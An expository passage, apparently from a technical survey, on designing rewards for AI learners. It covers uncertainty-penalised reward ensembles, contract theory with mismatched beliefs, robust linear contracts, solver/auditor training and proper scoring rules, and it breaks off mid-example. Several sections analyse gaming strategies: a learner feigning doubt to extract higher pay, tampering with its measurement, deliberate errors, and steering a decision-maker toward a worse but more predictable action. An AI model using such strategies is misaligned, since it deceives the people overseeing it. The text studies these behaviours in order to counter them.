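The effective reward is useful only if $p$ is *calibrated*, meaning that events with a predicted probability of 0.8 happen about 80 per cent of the time. If every reward model exaggerates its scores, the penalty changes too. Multiplying all ten scores by 10 with $\beta$ at 1 has the same effect on the learner as reducing $\beta$ to 0.1 with the original scores.

Hahami and colleagues trace some miscalibration to the training labels. A pair of answers that would split people 51 to 49 gets the same label as one that would split them 99 to 1. They recommend labels that record the annotator's confidence, and training methods that reward accurate probabilities.

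*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble and a single model with a normal distribution over its final-layer weights. No method was best everywhere. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the starting model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. Increasing model size helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately didn't train a learner on the resulting rewards, so their ranking may not predict which method best resists exploitation.

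Pan and colleagues calibrate their reward model on answers that it didn't train on. They widen or narrow its predicted ranges until about 90 per cent of the true scores fall inside. This coverage is guaranteed for new answers only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. A learner that searches for high scores changes the distribution of new answers, and Pan and colleagues accept that a severe shift could make the ranges unreliable. The reward-setter could calibrate again on fresh answers as training proceeds, but this requires new human judgements.

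### Good answers that look suspicious

The suspect answer might be a better solution that two of the reward models wrongly scored −1. Its effective reward at $\beta=1$ is still 0.18, so the learner gets more reward for giving the plain answer, even if it has correctly identified the suspect one as good.

Suppose such an answer is truly worth 1 if the eight models are right and −1 if the other two are. It is then better than the plain answer if its chance of being good is above 65 per cent. The ensemble's estimate of that chance is 80 per cent. If the learner found the answer by searching for high scores, the real chance may be well below 65 per cent, in which case the penalty helps. But the real chance may be close to 100 per cent if the learner chose the answer because it understands the subject, and then the penalty does harm. The reward-setter sees the same ten scores in both cases, so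 the effective reward, like the best estimate that selected the broken pump, doesn't depend on what the learner knows.

In the LoRA ensemble experiments, the penalty improved the final quality of the summaries, but the researchers suspect that it also kept the learner from exploring unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. Yu and colleagues similarly object to limits on how far the whole distribution of answers may move, because these can block better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty applies to individual answers, but it also favours familiar ones. In one of their examples, it moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. It might have lowered the rank of a correct answer in an unusual format.

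Instead of trusting or punishing a doubtful answer, a system can get more information about it. Hahami and colleagues mention a system that refers uncertain cases to a stronger language model. In the example, if a judge could tell which of the ten reward models were right, the learner would earn 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. But the judge would have to understand the answer, and the learner may be the only one that does.

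## Paying an agent whose picture of the world is unknown

A reward-setter that has such a judge and knows how the world works can still fail to get the action it wants, because the learner acts on its own beliefs, which the reward-setter can't see. For instance, the learner that wrongly trusted pump X proposed Y only if the reward for a working Y was more than 4.5 times the reward for a working X. Yılmaz and colleagues study how a reward-setter can find the right rewards while still working out the learner's beliefs.

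They use the standard setting of contract theory, in which actions cost the agent something and the principal pays the agent with its own money. Neither assumption fits software very well, but they make the mathematics easiest to follow.

### Two possible learners and one payment

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.8 if the learner makes an effort and 0.2 if it idles. Effort reduces the learner's utility by 0.2, and idling doesn't reduce it. The reward-setter knows all this but doesn't know which of two learners it faces. An accurate learner believes effort succeeds with probability 0.8, while a doubtful one believes the probability is only 0.5. Both are right about idling, and the reward-setter considers the two learners equally likely.

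If the reward-setter pays $t$ for a success, a learner that gives effort a success probability of $b$ will work when

$$b\,t-0.2\;\ge\;0.2\,t,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad t\;\ge\;\frac{0.2}{b-0.2}$$

The accurate learner therefore works for 1/3 and the doubtful one for 2/3. Let $v$ be the value of a success to the reward-setter.

| Payment for a success | Who works | Reward-setter's average gain |
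|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | $0.2v$ |
| 1/3 | The accurate learner | $0.5v-0.17$ |
| 2/3 | Both | $0.8v-0.53$ |

The payment of 1/3 is best when $v$ is between about 0.56 and 1.22, and 2/3 is best above that.

If $v$ is 2, the reward-setter should pay 2/3 and can expect to gain 1.07. If it knew which learner it had, it could pay the accurate one less, and its average gain would rise to 1.20. It can find out which learner it has by offering 1/3 once and watching whether the learner works. This test lowers its expected gain in that round by 0.23, but knowing the answer raises its expected gain by 0.13 in every later round, so two more rounds make up the loss. If the reward-setter sees only results and not actions, it learns more slowly. One success at a payment of 1/3 raises the probability that the learner is accurate only from 0.5 to 0.8.

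### The cheapest contract under someone else's beliefs

In the model of Yılmaz and colleagues, a task has several steps. At each step, the reward-setter sees the current state $s$ and offers a payment $b(s,s')$ for each state $s'$ that could come next. Let $\mu^P$ be the true probabilities of the next state and $\mu^A$ the probabilities the learner believes. Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of action $a$, and $V^A(s')$ what the learner expects to gain from $s'$ onwards. The cheapest way to get action $a$ is the solution to

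$$\min_{b\ge 0}\;\sum_{s'}\mu^P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s,s')$$

subject to the following condition for every other action $a'$:

$$\sum_{s'}\mu^A(s'\mid s,a)\big[b(s,s')+V^A(s')\big]-c(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}\mu^A(s'\mid s,a')\big[b(s,s')+V^A(s')\big]-c(s,a')$$

This is a *linear program*, because the cost and the conditions are all weighted sums of the payments, and standard software solves such problems quickly. The reward-setter works backwards from the last step, solving one program for each action and choosing the action that leaves it best off after payment. Contract theory usually adds the constraints that payments cannot be negative, which economists call *limited liability*, and that the learner must expect at least zero from taking part, since it can always quit without penalty.

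The cheapest contract tends to pay for outcomes whose probability the learner overestimates, because the learner acts on the payment it expects, while the contract's average cost depends on the true probabilities. Suppose effort produces an exceptional result 1% of the time and idling never does, but the learner believes effort produces one 25% of the time. Paying 0.8 for exceptional results alone is enough to make it work, since it expects to receive 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The true average cost is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, compared with 0.27 to get effort from the accurate learner.

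Something similar happened in simulations with randomly generated problems. When the principal and the agent held different beliefs, the contracts promised more than when their beliefs matched, but the principal paid out less and ended up better off. The agent received less than it expected. An agent that noticed this would revise its beliefs, but the one in these simulations never does. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) lets both sides learn. The principal first estimates the payments needed to change the agent's behavior, then uses them to steer it. Total welfare approaches the best possible if the agent learns reasonably well and explores enough.

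If the learner holds certain beliefs, no contract can induce the action the principal wants. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the general condition, which is that a principal can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions produces the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, at a lower cost. When the principal and the learner have different beliefs, the condition applies to the learner's probabilities. If the learner thinks that effort succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the same as idling, it expects idling to give the same results at a lower cost, and no payment will induce it to make the effort. If it thinks that effort succeeds 21 per cent of the time, the payment has to be 20.

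### Learning the beliefs from the actions

The reward-setter in Yılmaz and colleagues' algorithm starts with a finite list of models the learner might hold, all equally likely. Before each episode, it draws one model at random from its posterior, computes the cheapest contracts for a learner with that model, and commits to them. Then it watches what the learner does and updates its probabilities:

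$$P_{t+1}(\mu)\;\propto\;P_t(\mu)\prod_h \pi_\mu(a_h\mid s_h)$$

Here $\pi_\mu(a_h\mid s_h)$ is the probability that a learner with model $\mu$ would take the observed action $a_h$ in state $s_h$. Only the actions are evidence about the learner's model, because the real world determines which state follows each action, whatever the learner believed.

*Thompson sampling*, which draws a model at random, keeps the reward-setter experimenting. In the example with two learners, the reward-setter draws the accurate learner half the time and offers 1/3, and the response reveals which learner it is dealing with. When it draws the doubtful learner, it offers 2/3 and finds out nothing, because both learners would work. It therefore needs two episodes on average to identify the learner.

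In the experiments, each list had 300 models, and each run lasted 200 episodes. When episodes had three steps, the posterior settled on the learner's actual model for all five lists the researchers tried. When episodes had only one step, the reward-setter sometimes saw too few situations to tell similar models apart, so some wrong models kept a positive probability.

The researchers then removed the learner's actual model from the lists. If the principal assumed that the learner always takes its best action, each candidate would give every other action a probability of zero. One unexpected action would then rule out a candidate, and a few could rule out the whole list. The researchers therefore had the principal assume only that the learner tends to prefer better actions. The closest candidate, which was very close to the actual model, always kept some probability, but so did several others,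 and the posterior never settled. The principal lost less when the list had more candidates near the actual model, although the contracts then fluctuated more.

Yılmaz and colleagues found that small errors in the estimated model sometimes caused large losses, and the two-learner example suggests why. Suppose the learner believes effort succeeds with probability 0.50, but the closest candidate on the list has 0.51. The cheapest contract for that candidate pays 0.645. The learner needs 0.667 to make an effort, so it idles, and at $v=2$ the reward-setter's gain drops from 1.07 to 0.27. If the candidate had 0.49 instead, the reward-setter would have paid 0.69 and lost only 0.02. The linear program pays just enough to make the learner indifferent, so it would be wise to add a small margin in case the estimate is slightly off.

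Dütting and colleagues use a similar asymmetry to explain why principals can learn some kinds of contract faster than others. If a contract pays a fixed share of the result, setting the share slightly too high costs only slightly more. Contracts that pay a separate amount for each outcome have no such simple safe direction in which to err. Over $T$ rounds with an unknown agent whose actions are hidden, the best learning method for fixed shares has a total shortfall, or *regret*, of about $T^{2/3}$. For separate payments on $m$ outcomes, no method can guarantee regret below about $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round is 0.01 for fixed shares and 0.32 for separate payments.

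The algorithm for mismatched beliefs has no such guarantee yet. It has been tested only in small, artificial settings, and it assumes that the reward-setter knows the learner's costs and sees every action.

### Contracts for the worst case

A reward-setter that doesn't trust its probabilities for the two learners could choose the payment with the best worst case. Paying 2/3 guarantees an expected gain of $0.8v-0.53$, and paying nothing guarantees $0.2v$. Paying 1/3 guarantees less than paying nothing, because the doubtful learner idles and still collects when it gets lucky. The reward-setter therefore pays 2/3 once $v$ is above 0.89. At $v=1$, its expected gain is 0.27 with either learner, compared with an average of 0.33 from paying 1/3. But if it also considers a learner that thinks effort is useless, paying nothing has the best worst case, however valuable success is.

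The best-known result on worst-case contracts, from Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), concerns uncertainty about the agent's possible actions rather than its picture of the world. The principal knows some of these actions but thinks there may be others, and has no idea what they are. Among all contracts with non-negative payments, one that pays the agent a fixed share of output gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff.

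It is easy to see why a fixed share guarantees anything. Suppose the agent gets a share $\alpha$ of the output, and the actions the principal knows about let it expect at least $V_A$ after costs. Having more options can't make the agent worse off, so whatever it does, it expects to be paid at least $V_A$. The principal keeps $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit it pays, so

$$\text{principal's expected gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,V_A$$

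For example, if the agent gets a third of the output and can count on 400, the principal can count on 800.

An example from Dütting and colleagues shows the risk of a cleverer contract. The output is worth 0, 1 or 7. The agent can do nothing, at no cost, and produce 0. It can make a moderate effort, at a cost of 1, and produce 1 or 7 with equal probability. Or it can work hard, at a cost of 2, and produce 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. If these are the only actions, the best contract pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing for anything else. The agent then works hard and earns 0.5 on average after costs.

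Now suppose the agent also has a free shortcut that produces 7 slightly more than one time in six and 0 otherwise. The agent earns slightly more than 0.5 on average from the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut instead of working, and the principal's average gain falls from 3.5 to about 0.67. The following comparison applies Carroll's analysis to this example.

| Contract | Gain if the agent has only the known actions | Guaranteed gain |
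|---|---|---|
| 3 for an output of 7 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Half of the output | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 58 per cent of the output | 2.5 | 1.07 |

The last row gives the best possible guarantee. For a known action with cost $c$ and average output $E$, the best share is $\sqrt{c/E}$, which guarantees the principal $(\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{c})^2$. The principal picks the known action with the largest guarantee.

To prove that no other contract does better, Carroll draws a graph of pay against output. Every action the agent could have gives an average output and an average pay, which together mark a point within the region spanned by the contract's graph. The agent will reject any point that pays less than $V_A$. Among the remaining points, Carroll takes the one where the principal keeps the least and draws a straight line that touches the edge of the region there. This line is itself a contract, and it pays at least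 as much as the old one for every output, so $V_A$ can't fall. It also links the principal's gain to the agent's pay, as in the inequality above, so the guarantee can't fall either. If the line pays something for zero output, the principal can subtract that amount everywhere without changing what the agent does.

For the contract that pays 3 for an output of 7, the line runs from no pay at an output of 0 to a pay of 3 at an output of 7, so the agent gets 3/7 of the output. This pays the same as the original contract for outputs of 0 and 7, and more for an output of 1. The agent can now count on 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the principal's guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95.

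This robustness can be expensive. Dütting and colleagues report that when the agent has $n$ known actions and no others, the best fixed share may earn the principal as little as $1/n$ of what the best contract would. The principal can do better than a fixed share by choosing the share at random. *Optimal Robust Contract Design (2024)* proves that the best random contract still pays a share of output, and that its advantage over a fixed share can be arbitrarily large.

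Carroll assumes that the principal and the agent agree on how likely each action is to produce each outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that is unsure about the world. *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025) drops this assumption. In one example, low, medium and high effort cost the agent 0, 8 and 20 and produce 40, 80 and 120 on average. Both sides agree on these averages, but the agent may believe anything about how widely output varies. If it gets 3/10 of the output, it expects 12 from low effort and 16 from medium or high effort after subtracting the cost of effort, whatever it believes about the variation. It is therefore willing to choose high effort, which leaves the principal with 84 on average.

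A fixed share isn't always best. If medium effort costs only 5, the agent needs 3/8 of the output to choose high effort, which leaves the principal with 75. The principal does better to give the agent everything above 80 and nothing below. Some agents will then make a medium effort and others a high one, depending on their beliefs, but the principal expects to keep 80 either way. Rosenthal proves that the best contract always gives the agent either a fixed share of the output or a share of the output above some threshold. If the output can vary widely enough, a fixed share is best, and neither choosing a contract at random nor offering a menu of contracts improves the guarantee. Under further conditions on what agents may believe, the result extends to agents that are also wrong about the averages, as the doubtful learner is.

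### A learner that knows it is being studied

So far, the learner has responded to each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the reward-setter tests the accurate learner with a payment of 0.4. Working is worth 0.12 to the learner and idling 0.08, so it does better to work in that round. But if it idles, the reward-setter will mistake it for the doubtful learner and pay 2/3 from then on. The learner gives up 0.04 once and gains 0.21 in every later round. Asking the learner which type it is wouldn't help, because it would claim to be the doubtful one.

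*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) gives the reward-setter a defence against an agent that tries to mislead it. The agent has a private type, redrawn each round, and knows the reward-setter's algorithm. The reward-setter sees only its own reward and the type the agent reports. But the agent discounts the future, so a reward one round later is worth only $\gamma < 1$ times as much to it. The reward-setter exploits this by waiting before it uses what it has learned. If the agent's current actions cannot affect the offers it receives for the next $\ell$ rounds, it can gain at most an amount proportional to $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ by misleading the reward-setter.

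In the example, with $\gamma=0.9$, a delay of 37 rounds makes idling unprofitable. With $\gamma=0.99$, the delay has to be 624 rounds. If the learner didn't discount and expected to continue forever, no delay would be long enough.

Once the agent cares mainly about the current round, the reward-setter needs rules that make the truth its best report. Let $\pi(x\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the reward-setter makes move $x$ after hearing type $\theta$, and let $V(\theta,x)$ be what an agent of type $\theta$ expects from that move. The truth is the best report if

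$$\sum_x \pi(x\mid\theta)\,V(\theta,x)\;\ge\;\sum_x \pi(x\mid\theta')\,V(\theta,x)\quad\text{for every false report }\theta'$$

Restricting itself to such rules costs the reward-setter nothing. Whatever it could achieve with a rule under which agents lie, it could also achieve with a truthful rule that builds the lies in. (Economists call this the *revelation principle*.)

The reward-setter doesn't know $V$, so it has to learn it from the agent's choices. Wu and colleagues represent each type's preferences as a direction. The reward-setter offers options that point in different directions, and the agent picks the one closest to its own. If the agent never picks the middle option over many rounds, the reward-setter concludes that no type's preferences lie in the sector around that option. If the agent does pick it, the reward-setter halves the sector and tests each half. This narrows the preferences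 down so quickly that the tests take up a negligible part of a long interaction. The reward-setter then uses only rules that would keep the agent truthful, with a small margin, under all the preferences it still considers possible.

The expected regret over $T$ rounds is provably at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}(\log T)^3$. Regret is measured against a reward-setter that knew everything from the start and faced an agent that cared only about the present. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but this may take a very long time because the constant can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The agent in the proof also knows the true odds. The tests only measure how the agent ranks its options, so they might work equally well for an agent with fixed false beliefs, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

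### Choosing rewards by the behaviour they produce

A reward-setter could also try out several rewards and keep the one that leads to the best behaviour, without working out what the learner believes. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They count a model as having an incentive to do something only if training makes the model more likely to do it, so the definition applies whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

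They train two models together. A *solver* answers questions, and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the solver gets $r_A$ for an answer that is good or that nobody checks, and $r_M$ if the auditor catches a bad one. Earlier training has also left it with a tendency to give persuasive but wrong answers, which is worth $\Omega$ to it. The auditor gets $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for each false alarm. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when

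$$\Pr(\text{good answer})=\frac{r_{\text{catch}}-r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}},\qquad \Pr(\text{check})=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M}$$

The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the first formula. If the auditor gets 1 for a catch, −0.1 for a check and −0.5 for a false alarm, 60 per cent of the answers are good. With $\Omega=0.5$ and a gap of 2 between $r_A$ and $r_M$, the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. Doubling the gap halves the checks to an eighth but leaves the share of good answers at 60 per cent. Saunders's rare checks with large penalties avoided this problem because the reward-setter fixed how often to check. An auditor that learns will check less once the solver seems reliable.

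Training doesn't generally settle at this balance either, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as it proceeds. They first assign a value to each outcome: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for an error it catches, 0.1 if the solver declines to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that nobody notices. The training rewards are separate from these values and come from a list of eight sets. A controller picks one set by Thompson sampling, trains both models on it for a while, measures the resulting value on separate problems, and picks again. It gives old measurements less weight, because a set of rewards that works early in training may not work later.

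In the experiment, two 7-billion-parameter models wrote and tested computer code. The share of problems with a wrong solution fell from 62 to 29 per cent under the changing rewards, but stayed at about 60 per cent under two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone. On a different benchmark, the share of wrong solutions was 57 per cent under the changing rewards and 84 per cent under one of the fixed sets. But the solver trained under the changing rewards declined to answer much more often there. It solved fewer problems overall than the model trained on that fixed set, and it scored lower than the untrained model on the researchers' own scale of values. The researchers ran each method only once.

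This approach doesn't require a list of the learner's possible beliefs or a theory of how it makes decisions, but the reward-setter must be able to recognise good behaviour. Here, the controller could do so by running the code against reliable tests. If it had relied on people who overlook certain errors, it would have favoured rewards that taught the models to make those errors.

### Learners without costs or wages

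An AI company doesn't pay its software wages, and effort doesn't tire software. If rewards are free, the reward-setter in the two-learner example can offer 10 for a success, and both learners will work, whatever the success is worth. If effort is also free, any positive reward is enough, because both learners think effort improves their chances. The threshold of 1.22 disappears, and so does the need to find the cheapest contract.

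Large rewards can cause other problems, though. The penalty for drifting from the reference model works much like a worker's dislike of effort, since the learner gives up something by changing its behaviour. A larger reward outweighs this penalty for good answers, but also for every answer that the reward overrates by mistake.

Making all the rewards larger also doesn't help when the learner is wrong about which action is better. The learner that wrongly trusted pump X would still propose it if the rewards for both pumps were ten times as large. The rewards must therefore still satisfy the incentive constraint in the learner's own model, and the reward-setter can still use the learner's actions to infer that model. Instead of minimizing rewards, the reward-setter could look for ones that satisfy the constraint by a wide margin under every model it thinks the learner is likely to have. But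 it would have to be sure that it knew more about pumps than the learner did. If the learner were right about X and Y, the higher reward for Y would probably leave the reward-setter with a broken pump.

Carroll's result becomes simpler without wages. The principal gave the agent less than the full output only because it wanted to keep some for itself. A reward-setter who pays no wages can base the reward on the full value of the output, as if selling the project to the agent. A learner with accurate beliefs will then take an unknown action only if that action produces at least as much value as the known ones. But Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit an agent that might be able to steal the output, and a learner that can tamper with the camera is in a similar position.

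The defence against strategic learners is harder to transfer, because it depends on the learner being impatient. A learner whose training scores each episode separately has no obvious reason to give up reward now for the sake of later episodes. But if it did come to care about later episodes, its training would not guarantee that it discounted them enough for a delay to work.

Inferring beliefs from actions also takes many offers, because each response shows only whether the learner's probability is above or below some threshold. An offer of 1/3 separates the accurate learner from the doubtful one, but a learner that gave effort a probability of 0.6 would turn it down, as the doubtful one does. The reward-setter could instead ask the learner for its probability, if the payment rule made the honest number the learner's best answer.

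## Paying the learner for its own forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* is a formula, fixed in advance, that sets the learner's reward based on its forecast and what then happens. The learner maximizes its expected reward by reporting its honest probability.

Let $q$ be the reported probability of some event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is

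$$S(q,y)=1-(q-y)^2$$

A learner that believes the probability is $p$ expects to earn

$$p\,\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]+(1-p)\,\big[1-q^2\big]=1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

The learner's report $q$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q=p$. If the learner believes the event has probability 0.8, it expects a reward of 0.84 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from reporting 1. Simpler formulas can encourage exaggeration. If the reward were $q$ when the event happens and $1-q$ when it doesn't, the same learner would expect 0.68 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from reporting 1.

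Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is also proper, since an honest report earns as much as any other. Under a *strictly* proper rule, the honest report is the only best one. All proper rules have the same geometry. Let $G(p)$ be what an honest learner with belief $p$ expects to earn, which is $1-p(1-p)$ for the quadratic rule. Reporting $q$ means choosing the straight line that touches this curve at $q$, and the learner's expected pay is the height of that line at $p$. The curve is convex, so no such line rises above it, and the learner can expect no more than $G(p)$, which it gets by reporting $p$.

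The curve also gives the learner a reason to find things out. If it has no idea whether a pump works, it reports a probability of 0.5 and expects a reward of 0.75. If it could run a decisive test first, it would expect a reward of 1.

As with rewarding results, the reward-setter only has to see whether the pump worked. It can then use the learner's probabilities in place of its own. Getting the learner to report its private type truthfully was harder, because the right rewards depended on the learner's preferences.

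### Language models that state their confidence

Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, this encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence $q$ beside its answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

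$$c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, a model that reports $q=p$ has an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

Only some proper rules can be added to the reward for correctness in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no limit, would encourage deliberate mistakes. Suppose the model's best answer has an even chance of being right. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected reward would be 0.5 for correctness minus 0.69 for uncertainty, or −0.19. If the model instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported a confidence of 0, it would get 0. Deliberate errors would therefore score higher whenever its best answer was less than about 65 per cent likely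 to be right. Under the quadratic rule, the uncertain answer has an expected reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for the deliberate error.

### When the forecast decides the action

Suppose the reward-setter uses the forecasts to choose what to do. Action A would succeed with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.1, and only the learner knows this. The reward-setter asks for a forecast for each action, takes the action with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast with the quadratic rule. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody finds out whether the other action would have succeeded.

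If the learner reports honestly, the reward-setter chooses A, and the learner expects a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it instead calls A hopeless and reports B honestly, the reward-setter chooses B, and the learner expects 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. It earns more because B's failure is easier to predict. The learner would expect even more from an action that was certain to fail, since it could earn 1 by forecasting the failure.

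Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. It affects the *decision markets* that the economist Robin Hanson had proposed in 1999, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's forecasts are a 2/3 chance for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really 1/3 and agrees with the wind forecast. Each trader earns the amount by which their forecast outscores the previous one. If the last trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, the solar bets are cancelled, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment,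 and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

A rule that treats success and failure alike can't avoid this. Under such a rule, an honest forecast of 0.1 has the same expected score as one of 0.9, and because $G$ is convex, an honest forecast of 0.5 can't have a higher expected score than either. The remedies therefore have to change what the reward-setter does or what it rewards.

### Giving every action a chance

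Chen and colleagues have the decision-maker choose at random, with some probability $\varphi(a)$ of taking each action $a$. It then divides the score by that probability:

$$\frac{S(q_a,\,y)}{\varphi(a)}$$

Suppose the reward-setter takes the action with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent of the time. If the learner is honest, the reward-setter scores the forecast for A with probability 0.9 and divides the score by 0.9, so the probability cancels. The same happens for B with 0.1. The learner therefore expects 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66 from honest forecasts, as if the reward-setter had tested both actions. If it calls A hopeless, it expects 0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41.

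Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks. They will prepare equally for all the questions if each has some chance of being marked and the less likely ones count for correspondingly more.

Learners have a strict incentive to report honestly, however the final decision is made, only if every action has some chance of being chosen. In the proof, two learners disagree only about an action that the decision-maker will never take. Any given report then has the same expected score under either learner's beliefs, so no scoring rule can make each learner strictly prefer reporting its own belief.

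The drawback is that the reward-setter must sometimes take an action it has good reason to think is worse. In the example, its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.46. It could choose B only once in a thousand decisions, but the score for B would then be up to 1,000, and a learner would rarely see that score in training. Even that rate is too high if B might poison the water supply.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the need to choose actions at random by scoring forecasts of something that can be observed for every action. For example, the reward-setter could bench-test both pumps, pay for forecasts of the test results, and then always build the pump that looks better. These forecasts are useful only to the extent that the bench test predicts how the pumps will perform in use. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution*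 (2026), this and several other remedies are interchangeable ways to get an outcome that the advice cannot alter.

### Selling the learner a share in the outcome

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the rule that the principal always follows the expert's advice. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the principal pays the expert according to the forecast and the actual outcome. They call a payment rule proper if the expert can do no better than recommend the best action and forecast its outcome honestly.

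They first prove that a proper rule can give the expert a strict reason to be honest about only one feature of the outcome, its expected utility to the principal. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but one has a more predictable result. If the rule paid more for the predictable one, the expert would recommend it even if its expected utility were slightly lower.

Let $\mu$ be the expected utility of the recommended action, by the expert's beliefs, and $\hat\mu$ the value that the expert reports. When the principal has no private evidence, and leaving aside some edge cases, their characterisation is that a rule is proper if and only if its expected score has the form

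$$s(\hat\mu,\mu)=f(\hat\mu)\,(\mu-\hat\mu)+F(\hat\mu)$$

where $F$ is convex and $f$ is a non-negative *subgradient* of $F$, meaning the slope of a line that touches $F$ from below. If $f$ is positive, the expert strictly prefers to recommend the best action. In the general version, the principal sees some evidence of its own before acting, and the expert forecasts that evidence too.

The formula is the same tangent line as before, so the expert again does best by reporting $\mu$ honestly, which earns $F(\mu)$. Because $f$ is never negative, $F$ never falls as $\mu$ rises, so the expert gains nothing by steering the principal towards a worse action.

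Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret $f(\hat\mu)$ as a number of shares in the principal's project. Each share pays the utility $y$ that the principal obtains, and the expert gets or buys shares at prices that don't depend on the action. One of the simplest rules pays

$$\hat\mu\,y-\tfrac12\hat\mu^2$$

Here the price of the next small fraction of a share equals the amount that the learner already holds. If success is worth 1, a learner that recommends A expects a full share to pay 0.5, so it buys until the price reaches 0.5. The amount it buys reveals its estimate. It pays 0.125 for this half share and expects to receive 0.25, so its expected profit is 0.125. If it recommended B, it would buy a tenth of a share and expect a profit of 0.005.

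Giving the learner a fixed number of shares would reward it for results, which is enough to get the right pump but doesn't reveal how likely the pump is to work. The rising price adds that information. The reward-setter also doesn't have to write down its desirability function in advance, because it only has to value the outcome that occurs.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gets more information from the learner by making a stronger assumption. If the reward-setter knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount $\Delta$, it can reward the learner with the utility obtained plus $\Delta$ times an ordinary accuracy score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy term is too small to change the recommendation, but it makes forecasting the whole range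 of outcomes honestly strictly better for the learner. With $\Delta=0.3$, the learner expects a reward of 0.725 from A and 0.373 from B. If the reward-setter multiplied the accuracy score by 3 instead, the learner would expect 2.75 from A and 2.83 from B, and would recommend B.

### Several learners, or one with its own preferences

When the principal consults several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that it can't let any of them bet against the project, at least when any expert might turn out to hold decisive information. An expert who profits when the pump fails has a reason to recommend a bad pump. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does.

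*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead makes forecasters compete. The reward-setter takes the action with the most favourable forecast from anyone, and each forecaster's gain is the others' loss. Suppose two learners both know the truth about A and B, and each earns its own quadratic score minus the other's. If both call A hopeless, both earn 0. If one of them then reports A honestly, the reward-setter takes A, and the honest learner expects to score 0.75 against the other's 0.50, so it expects to earn 0.25. Neither learner has a reason to favour B for its predictability, because that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the reward-setter takes its most preferred action. This requires real competition, because two copies of one model that always gave the same answer would earn 0 whatever they reported.

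These rules assume that the learner cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who also prefers some decisions to others. The principal compensates the expert for any loss when the forecast leads to a decision the expert dislikes. A reward-setter could do the same for a learner that had picked up a preference for B during training, but it would have to know how strong that preference was.

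### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change an event even if the reward-setter does nothing. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast $p$ and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the probability of a run becomes

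$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

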